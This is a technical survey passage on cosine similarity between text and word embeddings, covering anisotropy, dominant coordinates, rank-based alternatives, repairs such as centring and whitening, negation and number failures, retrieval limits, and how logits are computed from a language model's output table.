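*The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) reports both the average cosine and IsoScore, because shifting every embedding by the same vector changes the average cosine but not IsoScore. IsoScore measures how evenly the variance is spread over all directions and equals 1 when it is perfectly even.

A shared offset raises all the cosines together, so a cosine of 0.9 may not indicate close similarity, but the most similar pairs can still rank highest. Such an offset often does less harm than a dominant coordinate that varies from text to text, which can change the ranking.

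### A few coordinates that decide the cosine

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) introduced the fourth and fifth measurements in *All Bark and No Bite*. They ran four language models of the time on random Wikipedia articles and sampled 500,000 token pairs. The last two columns of the table show how much of the variance in the original cosines is explained by the cosines recomputed after deletion.

| Vectors | Average cosine | Share from the largest coordinate | Explained after deleting 1 | Explained after deleting 3 |
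|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 82% | 23% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 5% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 57% | 30% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 12% | 15% |
| word2vec | 0.130 | 3% | 99.8% | 99% |
| GloVe | 0.104 | 11% | 99% | 95% |

In GPT-2, the largest coordinate contributes three quarters of the average cosine, but deleting it changes the pattern of similarities only a little. Much of its contribution must therefore be nearly the same for every pair. The next two coordinates contribute another 21%, and deleting all three removes most of the pattern. In BERT, deleting one coordinate does this. The similarities between the static word vectors don't depend so heavily on a few coordinates.

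Timkey and van Schijndel set each coordinate to zero in turn and used KL divergence to measure how much the models' predicted probabilities changed. The coordinates that dominate the cosine did not have a correspondingly large effect on the predictions, although the mismatch was smaller in BERT's last layer. The values of these coordinates correlated strongly with a token's position in the text and with punctuation, so two hidden states may have a high cosine for reasons unrelated to meaning.

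Word frequency also distorts cosines. Zhou and colleagues found in 2022 that cosine understates the similarity of frequent words in contextual embeddings. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Ai, 2026) summarizes that work and attributes the effect to the greater length of frequent words' vectors. But length alone can't produce the effect, because cosine divides it out.

Frequent words affect the embeddings of whole texts too. In *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026) multiplied text embeddings from three language models by the output table to find the highest-scoring tokens. For a passage about the inner workings of GPT, these included "the", "a", "in" and a comma. If embeddings of unrelated texts all point partly in the direction of the same common words, the cosine similarity between them increases.

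An uneven spread of embeddings across directions matters for any test based on differences between cosines. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), for example, tests for social bias by comparing how close two groups of words are to words such as "pleasant". *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) warns that an uneven spread can shrink or inflate the measured difference.

### Is anisotropy inherent to transformers?

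In 2019, Gao and colleagues traced anisotropy to rare tokens. Each training step lowers the scores of tokens that didn't come next. A rare token almost never comes next, so training repeatedly pushes its vector in much the same direction. Biś and colleagues later described the result as a shared drift, and found that subtracting the average vector removes nearly all the anisotropy.

*Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) tested this explanation on models that build their vectors from characters or bytes, which should suffer much less from rare tokens. All of these models had raised average cosine similarity in at least one layer, and it seemed even higher in those that both read and predicted characters or bytes. Outside text, three families of speech models averaged at least 0.2 in every layer. Most image transformers had high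 values in some layers, while most convolutional image networks, which don't use attention, had low values.

Godey and colleagues suggest that attention itself creates the offset. To focus on a few tokens, attention needs large dot products between queries and keys, which are easier to produce if queries and keys share a direction. When they added the same vector to all the inputs of an untrained transformer layer, its attention became more focused. As BERT's attention became more focused during training, the average query and the average key drifted in the same direction in the early layers and in opposite directions in the last ones.

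Their results are good evidence that rare tokens aren't the only cause of anisotropy, but "inherent" is too strong. One of the image transformers, MiT, was close to evenly spread, and another, ViT, had low average cosines in every layer. Contrastive training can also produce a transformer with well-spread embeddings. Parupudi measured an average cosine of 0.018 for one example, all-MiniLM-L6. Anisotropy also occurs in models without attention. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.9999 for the internal states of one such language model, Mamba-130M. At that value, the typical angle between two vectors is 0.8°, compared with 8° at 0.99.

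Recent work places more emphasis on training. Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, found that training concentrates unusually large gradients on a small set of directions that also stand out in the model's hidden states. They also found that the vectors of frequent tokens moved less between training checkpoints than those of rare tokens in the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, with a correlation of about −0.5 between frequency and movement. The correlations were about −0.2 and 0.1 in two EuroBERT models, which were trained on a more balanced mix of languages. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, studied 108 small language models and found that batch size and weight decay strongly affected how evenly the output table used its directions.

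So many factors affect how uneven, or anisotropic, a model's embeddings are that the model's type is a poor guide. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compared six recent large language models and found that gpt-oss-120b was about 60 times as anisotropic as the next most anisotropic model.

An uneven spread isn't always a fault, either. Embeddings that separate medical texts from legal ones must vary a lot along the direction between the two groups, so some unevenness is a sign that the model has learned such distinctions. Kulkarni and colleagues cite studies in which anisotropy didn't harm clustering, and another in which restoring an even spread often brought no statistically significant gain.

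### Nineteen measures on nineteen encoders

Parupudi compared cosine with eighteen other measures that need no fitting, to find when another measure does better. Of the nineteen encoders tested, ten had contrastive training and nine are plain language models whose hidden states serve as embeddings. Three of the seven datasets give graded similarity scores for pairs of sentences, two label paraphrases, and two label whether one sentence follows from another. Each measure's score is its Spearman correlation with the labels, which is 1 if the measure ranks all the pairs in the same order as the labels.

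The best alternative beat cosine by an average of 0.001 on the ten well-spread encoders and 0.055 on the nine crowded ones. These averages use the best alternative for each dataset, which favours the alternatives, but one rank-based measure gained 0.053 by itself. The table shows the average gain or loss relative to cosine.

| Measure | How it compares two vectors | Crowded | Well spread |
|---|---|---|---|
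| Rank correlation | Correlates the rank orders of their coordinates | +0.053 | 0.000 |
| Canberra | Sums the differences, each relative to the size of the two values | +0.051 | −0.004 |
| Bray–Curtis | Sums the differences and divides by an overall total | +0.039 | −0.001 |
| Fractional distance | Sums the square roots of the differences | +0.034 | −0.001 |
| Manhattan | Sums the differences | +0.028 | −0.001 |
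| Euclidean | Sums the squared differences | −0.006 | 0.000 |
| Chebyshev | Takes the largest difference | −0.115 | −0.042 |
| Dot product | Sums the products | −0.152 | −0.019 |

The successful measures all limit the influence of a single large coordinate. For example, if A = (50, 1, 2, 3), B = (20, 1, 2, 3) and C = (50, 3, 2, 1), then B differs from A only in the first coordinate, while C has A's last three coordinates in reverse order. Cosine similarity is higher between A and C (0.998) than between A and B (0.994) because C matches A on the largest coordinate. Replacing each value with its rank within its own vector turns A and B into (4, 1, 2, 3) and C into (4, 3, 2, 1), so the rank correlation is 1 for A and B but 0.2 for A and C.

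Across the nineteen encoders, the share of variance in the largest coordinate has a rank correlation of 0.86 with the gain and a linear correlation of 0.95, or 0.91 without GPT-2, an extreme case. Parupudi also checked other explanations. Model size doesn't account for the gain, which was 0.067 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.004 for SFR-Embedding-Mistral, though both have seven billion parameters. Scaling all vectors to length one barely changed the results. The crowded encoders also gained on all three types of task.

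Most of the crowded encoders are plain language models, so the lack of contrastive training could be the real reason. Two encoders break the pattern:

| Encoder | Contrastive training | Average cosine | Variance in the largest coordinate | Do alternatives help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No | 0.996 | 41.1% | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 0.572 | 15.0% | Yes |
| E5-Mistral | Yes | 0.406 | 2.6% | Yes |
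| Multilingual BERT | No | 0.445 | 0.5% | No |
| E5-large | Yes | 0.696 | 0.2% | No |
| all-MiniLM-L6 | Yes | 0.018 | 0.4% | No |

Alternatives to cosine similarity help with E5-Mistral, whose embeddings are crowded together despite contrastive training. They don't help with multilingual BERT, which had no contrastive training but has well-spread embeddings. Both exceptions suggest that geometry matters more than training here, but two models are weak evidence for separating the two effects.

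The average cosine would have been a poor guide here. It is higher for multilingual BERT than for E5-Mistral, and it is among the higher values in the study for E5-large, even though no other measure improves on cosine for that model. Spearman correlation depends only on the order of the pairs, so squeezing all the values towards 1 needn't change it. Parupudi's explanation for the failure of cosine, that nearly all pairs look alike, therefore can't be the whole reason. A dominant coordinate distorts the order by varying between embeddings, as in the example with A, B and C.

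To test whether the dominant directions cause the problem, Parupudi removed them from the embeddings. On the crowded encoders, removing the first principal direction reduced the alternatives' advantage over cosine by 38% and raised cosine's score from 0.324 to 0.364. Removing the first ten reduced the advantage by 87% and raised cosine's score to 0.417, while removing ten random directions reduced the advantage by only 10%. Parupudi acknowledges that the test isn't conclusive, because removing a direction also removes any other information it carries. On the well-spread encoders, removing the first ten principal directions lowered cosine's score by 0.014, which suggests they carried useful information.

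On the crowded encoders, switching from cosine to the best alternative measure raises the average score from 0.324 to about 0.38, a smaller gain than removing ten directions gives. The well-spread encoders average 0.602 with plain cosine, so choosing a better encoder, where that is possible, helps far more than changing the measure.

The 1% threshold should be used with some caution. Parupudi computed several measures of unevenness and chose this one because it best predicted the results on the same nineteen encoders. The share of the first principal direction predicted them almost as well. The texts were also short and mostly English, so the threshold may not apply to long documents.

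### Why another study found gains everywhere

Ai reports that a measure called recos beats cosine on static word vectors, older sentence encoders and modern ones alike. Recos divides the dot product by the largest value it could reach if you reordered the coordinates. When the dot product is positive, that means sorting both vectors from lowest to highest and taking the dot product of the sorted versions:

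recos(**u**, **v**) = **u**·**v** / (sorted **u** · sorted **v**)

Recos equals 1 whenever the coordinates of both vectors have the same rank order, even if their values aren't proportional. For example, (1, 5.5, 2, 4) and (1, 8.5, 2, 4) have a cosine of 0.98 and a recos of 1.

Ai tested eleven models on seven datasets of graded sentence similarity. Recos did better than cosine in 71 of the 77 combinations, tied in five and lost in one. The average gain was 0.29 on a scale where a perfect score is 100. That is 0.003 on Parupudi's scale, about a twentieth of the gain on crowded encoders. For BGE, E5 and GTE, the general-purpose text encoders in Ai's set, recos gained between 0.08 and 0.11 points, or about 0.001 on Parupudi's scale. Ai's results for these encoders therefore nearly agree with Parupudi's finding that nothing beats cosine on well-spread encoders. Ai and Parupudi differ mainly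 in whether they consider so small a gain worthwhile.

Ai and Parupudi also tested different models. Ai tested only static word vectors and encoders trained for a task, and even the model listed as BERT is a version adapted for comparing sentences. Ai didn't test plain language models, where Parupudi found the large gains. Ai's largest gains came from encoders with specialised training, such as CLIP (0.96 points), which was trained to match texts with images. Ai didn't measure how evenly any of the embeddings were spread, so we can't tell whether a dominant coordinate explains these gains.

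The gains are still notably consistent, though the 77 combinations aren't independent tests because they reuse the same eleven models and seven datasets. Recos and the rank correlation, unlike cosine, depend on the choice of axes, but neither study repeated its comparison on randomly rotated embeddings.

### Repairs and what they cost

The simplest fix is centring, or subtracting the average embedding from every vector. This removes a shared offset but does not correct a coordinate that varies too much, as the example with four groups of texts showed. The average also depends on the sample. In a collection of medical papers, centring removes what all medical papers have in common, so two papers that would look similar in a general library may look unrelated. Queries and documents need the same correction, and the average has to stay fixed when new texts arrive.

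Standardising also divides each centred coordinate by its standard deviation. In the example with four groups, this turns the vectors into (±1, ±1), so both coordinates count equally. Timkey and van Schijndel found that standardising brought cosines closer to human judgments of word similarity, and that the later layers of their models no longer seemed worse than the earlier ones. However, it gives a nearly constant coordinate whose variation is just noise the same weight as an informative one. It also rescales each coordinate separately, so it can miss a dominant direction spread over many coordinates.

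Removing the leading principal directions corrects for dominant directions whether or not they line up with individual dimensions. The usual version, published by Mu and Viswanath in 2018, first subtracts the average embedding. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* argues that this method discards information and that the right number of directions to remove differs between models. Parupudi's results support the objection, since removing ten directions helped the crowded encoders and hurt the others.

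Whitening doesn't require choosing how many directions to remove. But it amplifies the directions with the least variance, which may contain mostly noise. The sample should also contain many times more texts than coordinates. If it has no more texts than coordinates, whitening makes every pair equally similar, whatever the texts are about. With 500 texts and 768 coordinates, for example, the cosine between any two texts is −1/499.

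Rank-based measures need no sample. To use one in an ordinary search system, you can replace each coordinate with its rank within its vector, subtract the average rank, and store the result. The cosine similarity of two stored vectors is then the rank correlation of the original vectors. The ranks depend on the axes, so a system that rotates its embeddings before storing them may lose the benefit. Ranking also discards how far apart the coordinates are.

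Wu and colleagues propose a repair that uses the model's own output table instead of sample texts. It is for embeddings taken from a language model's final hidden states, and works in three steps:

1. Compute the singular value decomposition of the output table. This gives a set of perpendicular directions in the space of hidden states, ordered by how strongly they affect the logits.
2. Discard the directions at both ends of the list, where the effect is strongest and weakest.
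3. Describe each text embedding by its positions along the remaining directions, and compare these shorter vectors by cosine.

They chose the two ends after constructing a hidden state whose logits match token frequencies in ordinary text. Removing directions from either end changed the logits of the 100 most frequent tokens far more than removing directions from the middle did.

The filter was tested on 49 datasets for classification, clustering, retrieval and similar tasks, with embeddings obtained from a language model in two ways. One was to prompt the model to express the text in one word. The other was to repeat the text in the prompt, so that the model could use the whole first copy when processing the second.

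| Model and prompt | No filter | Half of the directions kept | One eighth kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, one word | 50.1 | 54.6 | 51.4 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, repeated text | 46.0 | 52.6 | 49.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, one word | 55.1 | 56.8 | 56.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, repeated text | 53.5 | 57.7 | 56.6 |
| Mistral 7B, one word | 49.5 | 51.5 | 52.4 |
| Mistral 7B, repeated text | 53.2 | 56.1 | 55.8 |

The filter improved the average score in every case. It also saves storage, since keeping an eighth of the directions shrinks a Llama embedding from 4,096 numbers to 512. For Qwen with the one-word prompt, the filter scored higher than whitening to the same length (54.6 against 53.0), even though whitening used a sample of texts.

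Shorter vectors alone don't explain the gain, since keeping a random half of Qwen's coordinates gave a score of 49.3. Frequent words may not fully explain it either. When Wu and colleagues removed the directions with the largest measured effect on frequent tokens, the score was 54.2, slightly lower than with the simpler rule. Discarding only the half with the weakest effect on the logits gave 53.2, while discarding only the half with the strongest effect gave 47.5, worse than no filter.

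Using the filter requires access to the output table, which providers of commercial encoders rarely publish. The user also has to decide how many directions to keep, and for Mistral, Wu and colleagues moved the range of directions by hand. Filtering can reduce performance on some tasks. For example, Qwen's classification score with the one-word prompt fell from 69.2 to 66.1 when only an eighth of the directions remained.

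### Choosing what to do

If labelled pairs are available, test any repair on half of them and confirm it on the rest before adopting it.

| What the measurements show | What to try |
|---|---|
| No coordinate holds more than about 1% of the variance, and random pairs have cosines near 0 | Use cosine as it is |
| No coordinate holds more than about 1%, but random pairs have high cosines | Use cosine for ranking, and judge a single score against those of random pairs |
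| One coordinate contributes most of the average cosine but hardly varies | Subtract the average embedding |
| One or a few coordinates hold much of the variance, and deleting them reorders the pairs | Standardise, or compare ranks |
| The first principal directions hold much of the variance, but no single coordinate does | Remove one to ten directions, or whiten with a large sample |
| The embeddings are a language model's final hidden states, and no sample of texts is available | Filter them with the output table, or compare ranks |
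| The embeddings are crowded and you are free to change the encoder | Switch to a well-spread encoder with contrastive training |

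## Checking what a high cosine similarity stands for

An encoder can pass every check on its geometry, with cosines near 0 for random pairs and no dominant coordinate, and still be wrong for a task. Its cosines reflect the kind of similarity its training rewarded, which depends on the training pairs.

| What training pulls together | What ends up close | What may surprise a user |
|---|---|---|
| Words with the same neighbours | Words that fit the same contexts | "Hot" is close to "cold" |
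| Paraphrases or translations | Texts that make the same statement | A question may be far from its answer |
| Questions and passages that answer them | Texts that are useful to each other | A passage can rank high without agreeing with the query |
| Products that people buy together | Products that complement each other | A printer is closer to its ink than to a rival printer |

### Similarity, relatedness and opposition

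"Cup" and "mug" are similar because they name nearly the same kind of thing. "Cup" and "coffee" are only related, since they often occur together. Opposites such as "hot" and "cold" are alike in almost every way except the property that matters. A thesaurus should list "mug" but not "coffee" under "cup", while a search engine might usefully return both.

Researchers test which relation between words a set of vectors captures by correlating its cosines with people's ratings of word pairs. *One Word Is Not Enough* (2025) describes three common sets of ratings. SimLex-999 covers genuine similarity, so "car" and "automobile" count as similar but "car" and "road" don't. MEN-3000 covers relatedness, and WordSim-353 mixes the two.

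*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) compares word vectors with human ratings of similarity (SimLex-999) and relatedness (MTurk-771). FastText, a set of static word vectors, reached a correlation of 0.753 on relatedness, while the best older model on similarity, BERT, reached 0.581. Vectors from a language model prompted with 48 examples reached 0.705 on similarity and 0.668 on relatedness. The paper concludes that the cosine between these vectors captures similarity instead of relatedness, which is too strong a claim for a gap of 0.037. Replacing cosine with the rank correlation of the coordinates raised the scores to 0.771 and 0.755 and reduced the gap to 0.016.

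Labelling each word pair by its relation shows what a high cosine similarity stands for more clearly than one overall correlation does. *Disentangling Similarity and Relatedness in Topic Models* (2026) assembled about 71,000 word pairs, including synonyms, antonyms, and objects with their usual locations. Three language models rated each pair separately for similarity and relatedness. On 659 pairs that people had also rated, the models' combined ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.89 for similarity and 0.88 for relatedness, so language models can now produce such labels with little human effort.

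### Negation and the effect of shared words

The best-known sentence similarity benchmark, STS-B, consists of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, points out that its scale mostly measures shared topic and detail and does not account for contradiction. Similarity scores from eight recent encoders had correlations of 0.84 to 0.89 with the ratings. Cao then negated the first sentence of each pair and checked whether the encoders scored that sentence as more similar to its negation than to its original partner.

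| Human rating of the original pair (0 to 1) | Negated copy scored higher |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 (at most the same topic) | 99% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 (roughly equivalent) | 52% |
| 0.8 to 1 (nearly or fully equivalent) | 23% |

An encoder can therefore score high on STS-B and still rank a contradiction above a paraphrase in almost a quarter of cases. SemAntoNeg is a harder test that combines negation with antonyms, and the encoder has to pick the one paraphrase among three candidates. The eight encoders averaged 59% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing, while the larger gte-Qwen2-7B reached 82%.

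In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026) used the sentence encoder SONAR to compare edits to a 44-word sentence stating that "additional funding may be available". Changing "may be" to "may very well be" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, while "may not be" gave 0.98, so the sentence with the reversed meaning scored higher than the near-copy. The difference might reflect the size of the edit, because "very well" adds two words and "not" adds only one. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) uses a better control by inserting either a negation or a harmless word at the same place.

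Shared wording distorts many such tests. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) measures word overlap as the number of words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across both. Overlap with the original instruction was about 0.72 for reversals made in the natural way, by changing a word or two, and about 0.06 for faithful restatements in new words. Comparing these two groups made cosine look worse than chance. The AUROC, the probability that a random pair with the same meaning scores higher than a random pair with opposite meanings, was exactly 0 in 13 of 18 tests.

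Frias then compared pairs with equal overlap, and the AUROC rose to between 0.44 and 0.815, where 0.5 is chance. When a reversal and a paraphrase both shared most of their words with the original, the two best encoders reached 0.79 to 0.90. Good encoders' embeddings do reflect a reversal, but a change of wording affects the cosine more. Each group had only ten pairs, and there was one annotator.

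A larger experiment by Li, Michail and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence Smith*, fits this explanation. They parsed sentences such as "The big snake bites the tiger" into graphs of who does what to whom, changed one element and turned the graphs back into text. They then checked whether 29 encoders put a sentence closer to its true paraphrase than to the altered version.

| Change | Example | Altered version scored at least as high |
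|---|---|---|
| Antonym | The small snake bites the tiger | 31% |
| Negation | The big snake doesn't bite the tiger | 29% |
| Swapped roles | The tiger bites the big snake | 21% |
| Missing detail | The big snake bites | 10% |
| Broader term | The big animal bites the tiger | 9% |

The encoder bge-base scored 0.95 on a combined measure of accuracy and AUROC when the true paraphrases kept most of the original words, but only 0.69 when they were freer.

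*ALEE* (Michail, Psychias et al., 2026) removed most of this advantage by comparing an English sentence and its altered version with a translation in another language. Across more than 275 languages, negation became the easiest change to detect, while swapped roles, antonyms and broader terms were harder. The hardest change therefore depends on what the altered text competes against, so it is too simple to say that encoders fail on negation. Accuracy was also about 15% lower for paragraphs than for single sentences, even though only one sentence had changed.

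### Why the cosine stays high when the meaning flips

Negating a phrase can shift its embedding in a consistent direction and still leave a very high cosine between the two embeddings. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) subtracts the embedding of "X" from that of "not X" in an encoder that matches images with text. The difference was 31% as long as an embedding and pointed in similar directions for different concepts; the average cosine between these differences was 0.62. If the embeddings of "X" and "not X" both have length one, a difference of length 0.31 means the cosine between them is 1 − 0.31²/2, or about 0.95.

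Cao used this information by giving more weight to the coordinates that best separated paraphrases from negations. Weights fitted on 200 SemAntoNeg examples raised the eight encoders' average accuracy on the remaining examples from 59% to 74%. Similar weights fitted on STS-B lowered the correlation with its human ratings by about one point. Cao therefore recommends using the weights only for tasks where negation matters.

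### Numbers

Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, used 1,000 questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" to test how well encoders handle numbers. Each question has two candidate answers that differ only in a number, here a 20% stake and a 5% stake. Thirteen encoders averaged 54% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The average was 62% for decimals such as 0.8 and no better than chance for four-digit numbers.

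In these questions, the right answer always has the larger of the two numbers when the question asks for "over" some value, and the smaller when it asks for "below". An encoder could therefore get every question right by associating "over" with large numbers and "below" with small ones, without comparing either number with the stated value, such as 15%. Most encoders fail to do even that reliably. This result doesn't prove that the numbers are missing from the embeddings, because a classifier trained on the embeddings might still recover them.

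### Analogies

If differences between word vectors represented relations, the step from "man" to "woman" would also lead from "king" to "queen". The usual test has three steps:

1. Compute "king" − "man" + "woman".
2. Rank every word in the vocabulary by its cosine with the result.
3. Remove the three words in the question and take the highest that remains.

The third step, removing the question words, can hide a failure. Let "man" be (1, 0), "woman" (1, 1), "king" (5, 0) and "queen" (5, 3). The first step gives (5, 1), whose cosine is 0.98 with "king" and "man" but only 0.94 with "queen". Removing the question words leaves "queen" as the closest word, even though the difference between "man" and "woman" is only a third as long as the difference between "king" and "queen". A fair baseline skips the subtraction and takes the nearest neighbour of "king", which is often "queen" anyway.

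According to Lee and colleagues, GloVe reached 75% on one set of analogies but less than 30% on BATS, a larger set. So success with one relation is weak evidence about another. In the studies they survey, gender, plurals and the link from country to capital appeared as directions in Llama 2, but the link from part to whole did not. Another study of two language models found directions for relations whose words often occur together, such as country and capital, but none for relations whose words occur together less often, such as company and chief executive. Before reading a relation from a vector difference, one can test it by averaging the difference over some known pairs and checking that it predicts other pairs better than the nearest-neighbour baseline.

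### Tversky's objection

Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, but human judgments may not be. In *Features of Similarity* (1977), the psychologist Amos Tversky found that people preferred to say that North Korea is similar to China rather than that China is similar to North Korea. He proposed comparing sets of features instead of points in a space:

similarity of a to b = θ f(shared features) − α f(features only a has) − β f(features only b has)

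Here f measures how much a set of features matters, and θ, α and β are weights. If people know more about China than about North Korea and α is larger than β, the formula gives the asymmetry Tversky observed.

He also argued that similarity violates the triangle inequality, the rule that going directly from A to C is never longer than going through B. For example, Jamaica resembles Cuba in geography and Cuba resembled the Soviet Union in politics, but Jamaica and the Soviet Union had little in common. Angles between vectors always satisfy this rule. If the vectors for Jamaica and the Soviet Union each have a cosine of 0.9 with the vector for Cuba, each angle is about 26°, so the angle between Jamaica and the Soviet Union is at most 52° and its cosine is at least 0.62. If the two cosines are 0.7, the third can be as low as −0.02, so the constraint matters mainly when the similarities are high.

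Psychologists who defended spatial models kept the distances but added other factors. Carol Krumhansl proposed in 1978 that perceived similarity also depends on how crowded the space is around each item. Robert Nosofsky argued in 1991 that many asymmetries come from a bias towards particular items, such as prominent ones, rather than from similarity itself. A softmax also produces asymmetries from symmetric dot products. Suppose "North Korea" has a dot product of 2 with "China" and 0 with two other countries, while "China" has a dot product of 2 with all three. The softmax probability of going from "North Korea" to "China" is then 0.79, but the probability of going from "China" to "North Korea" is only 0.33.

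The Jamaica example has a different answer. Its two comparisons concern different properties, geography and politics, and separate comparisons along suitable directions can keep these apart in a way that one overall cosine can't.

Some relations have a direction, which a symmetric score like cosine similarity can't represent. "It's a penguin" implies "it's a bird", but not the reverse. Opitz and colleagues describe embeddings that represent each text as a box. If a 2 by 3 penguin box lies entirely inside a 4 by 5 bird box, it covers only 6/20, or 30%, of the bird box.

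### Sets of documents that one vector may be unable to return

In search, all the relevant documents have to score higher than the rest, even when the relevant ones have little in common, as in a query for novels that are either from 1849 or by George Sand. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) prove that the number of coordinates in an embedding limits which sets of documents a query can return.

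Take *n* documents and suppose that for every possible set of *k* of them, some query scores those *k* at least 2γ higher than all the others. If documents and queries have length one, the number of coordinates *d* must satisfy

*d* ≥ ln(number of sets of *k* documents) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

The proof bounds how many queries fit into the space. Two queries that return different sets must be at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around them don't overlap. All these balls lie within a larger ball of radius 1 + γ, which has room for at most (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ of them. For a million documents and a score gap of 0.2, embeddings therefore need at least 12 coordinates to return every possible pair, 425 for every set of 100, and 3,296 for every set of 1,000.

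Weller and colleagues then built LIMIT, a dataset of 50,000 short descriptions of what people like. Each query has the form "who likes X?", and two documents answer it correctly. The single-vector encoders found at most about 20% of the right documents in their top 100 results, while BM25, a standard keyword method, found nearly all of them. In a version with only 46 documents, the best encoder found less than 60% of the right documents in its top two results. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given all 46 documents and the queries together, answered every query correctly.

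The theorem doesn't explain these failures. For 46 documents and pairs of answers, it requires only three coordinates at the same score gap. Weller and colleagues solved the task with 12 by optimising the vectors directly, while the encoders had up to 4,096. Later work also suggests that the problem lies in training. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) proves that the number of coordinates needed for the best achievable quality grows only logarithmically with the size of the collection. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) reports that on realistic benchmarks, too, encoders often perform far below what the positions of their document vectors would allow. The number of coordinates does limit retrieval for large and arbitrary sets of results, but for ordinary searches the difficulty of learning where to place the query seems to matter more.

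BM25's success on LIMIT depended on exact wording. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the documents of LIMIT's small version with synonyms, BM25's score dropped by 89%, compared with 39% for Qwen3 Embedding.

### Testing cosine for a particular use

1. **Write down the relation you want.** "Following one instruction also satisfies the other" is specific enough for people to label. "Similar meaning" isn't.
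2. **Collect labelled pairs with hard negatives.** Hard negatives are pairs that look alike but lack the relation. Include all four combinations of meaning and wording, as in the table below.
3. **Score random pairs from the same collection.** In Cao's tests, STS-B pairs with the lowest human ratings mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.8, but between 0.6 and 1 for the E5 encoders. A cosine of 0.75 can therefore be high in one model and low in another.
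4. **Score the same pairs by word overlap.** If overlap separates the labels as well as cosine does, the encoder adds nothing for this task. Also compute the AUROC separately for pairs with high and low overlap.
5. **Choose a threshold for this model and this domain.** Then test it on pairs that somebody else wrote.

These pairs all start from one of Frias's instructions, "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness":

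| | Similar wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | Withhold the study drug from every participant who reports chest tightness | Nobody with a tight chest should get the trial medicine |
| Opposite meaning | Administer the study drug to any participant who reports chest tightness | People with a tight chest should still get the trial medicine |

Frias also tested a system in use that compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm if their cosine similarity is below 0.60. It missed all 56 changes of meaning, because the lowest of them scored 0.83. Replacing "withhold" with "administer" gave 0.96. The system ranked pairs especially badly when "must" became "should" or a quantity changed. It raised no alarms on 15 faithful rewrites either, so the 0.60 threshold did not separate them from the rewrites that changed the meaning.

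A better threshold wouldn't have fixed this, since even thresholds tuned on the test data got at most 57% right, averaged over changed and faithful rewrites. Across nine encoder set-ups, the best threshold typically differed by 0.26 between pairs with high and low overlap. Frias tried a rule that combined cosine with overlap, but its accuracy fell from 75% on the data used to fit it to only 53%, barely above chance, on separately written texts.

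A threshold that does well in testing can still accept mostly wrong pairs if the relation is rare in practice. Suppose it accepts 95% of true duplicates and 2% of other pairs. Among 10,000 pairs, 100 of them duplicates, it accepts 95 duplicates and 198 other pairs, so about two-thirds of the accepted pairs are wrong. The test data should therefore have the same proportion of duplicates as the data used in practice, or the user should correct for the difference.

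If no threshold is good enough, cosine can still produce a shortlist for a model that reads both texts together. Kersting and colleagues compared the two approaches on 160 answers to questions about US regulations, using human judgments of whether the regulations supported each answer. When allowed to skip about 16% of the cases, gpt-oss-120b averaged 99% accuracy over supported and unsupported answers, compared with 51% for cosine thresholds. But a smaller model that also reads both texts, trained to detect contradictions, had an AUROC of only 0.53 on Frias's separately written texts, so the second model needs testing on the kinds of pairs it will judge.

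## Reading next-token scores from the output token table

The dot products of a language model's final hidden state with the rows of its output table determine the probability of each next token. They therefore have an exact meaning, whereas users have to test what a cosine between two texts measures.

### From the hidden state to probabilities

Let **x** be the vector that comes out of the last layer. A model with RMSNorm then takes three steps:

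1. Normalise: **h** = **g** ⊙ **x** / √(mean of the squared coordinates of **x**), where **g** holds the gains and ⊙ multiplies matching coordinates.
2. Score every token: ℓᵢ = **w**ᵢ·**h**, where **w**ᵢ is the row of token *i* and ℓᵢ is its logit. Some models also add a fixed number *b*ᵢ for each token, called a bias.
3. Apply the softmax: *p*ᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σ exp(ℓⱼ), where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

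Take **x** = (3, 3) and gains of (2, 1). The root mean square is 3, so the division gives (1, 1) and the gains turn this into **h** = (2, 1). The raw vector (300, 300) would give the same **h**, so the length of the raw hidden state has no effect on the prediction. With a vocabulary of three tokens, the scores are:

| Token | Row | Logit | Probability | Cosine with **h** | Probability if cup's row doubles |
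|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| glass | (1, 0.5) | 2.5 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| car | (−1, 0) | −2 | 0.004 | −0.89 | 0.0003 |

"Glass" points in exactly the same direction as **h**, but "cup" has the highest logit because its row is longer. A logit is the product of the length of **h**, the length of the row and the cosine between them. Doubling the row of "cup" raises its logit from 3 to 6 and its probability to 0.97, while every cosine stays the same. Ranking tokens by cosine therefore may not match the model's ranking. Doubling the row of "car" would instead lower its logit to −4, because that row points away from **h**.

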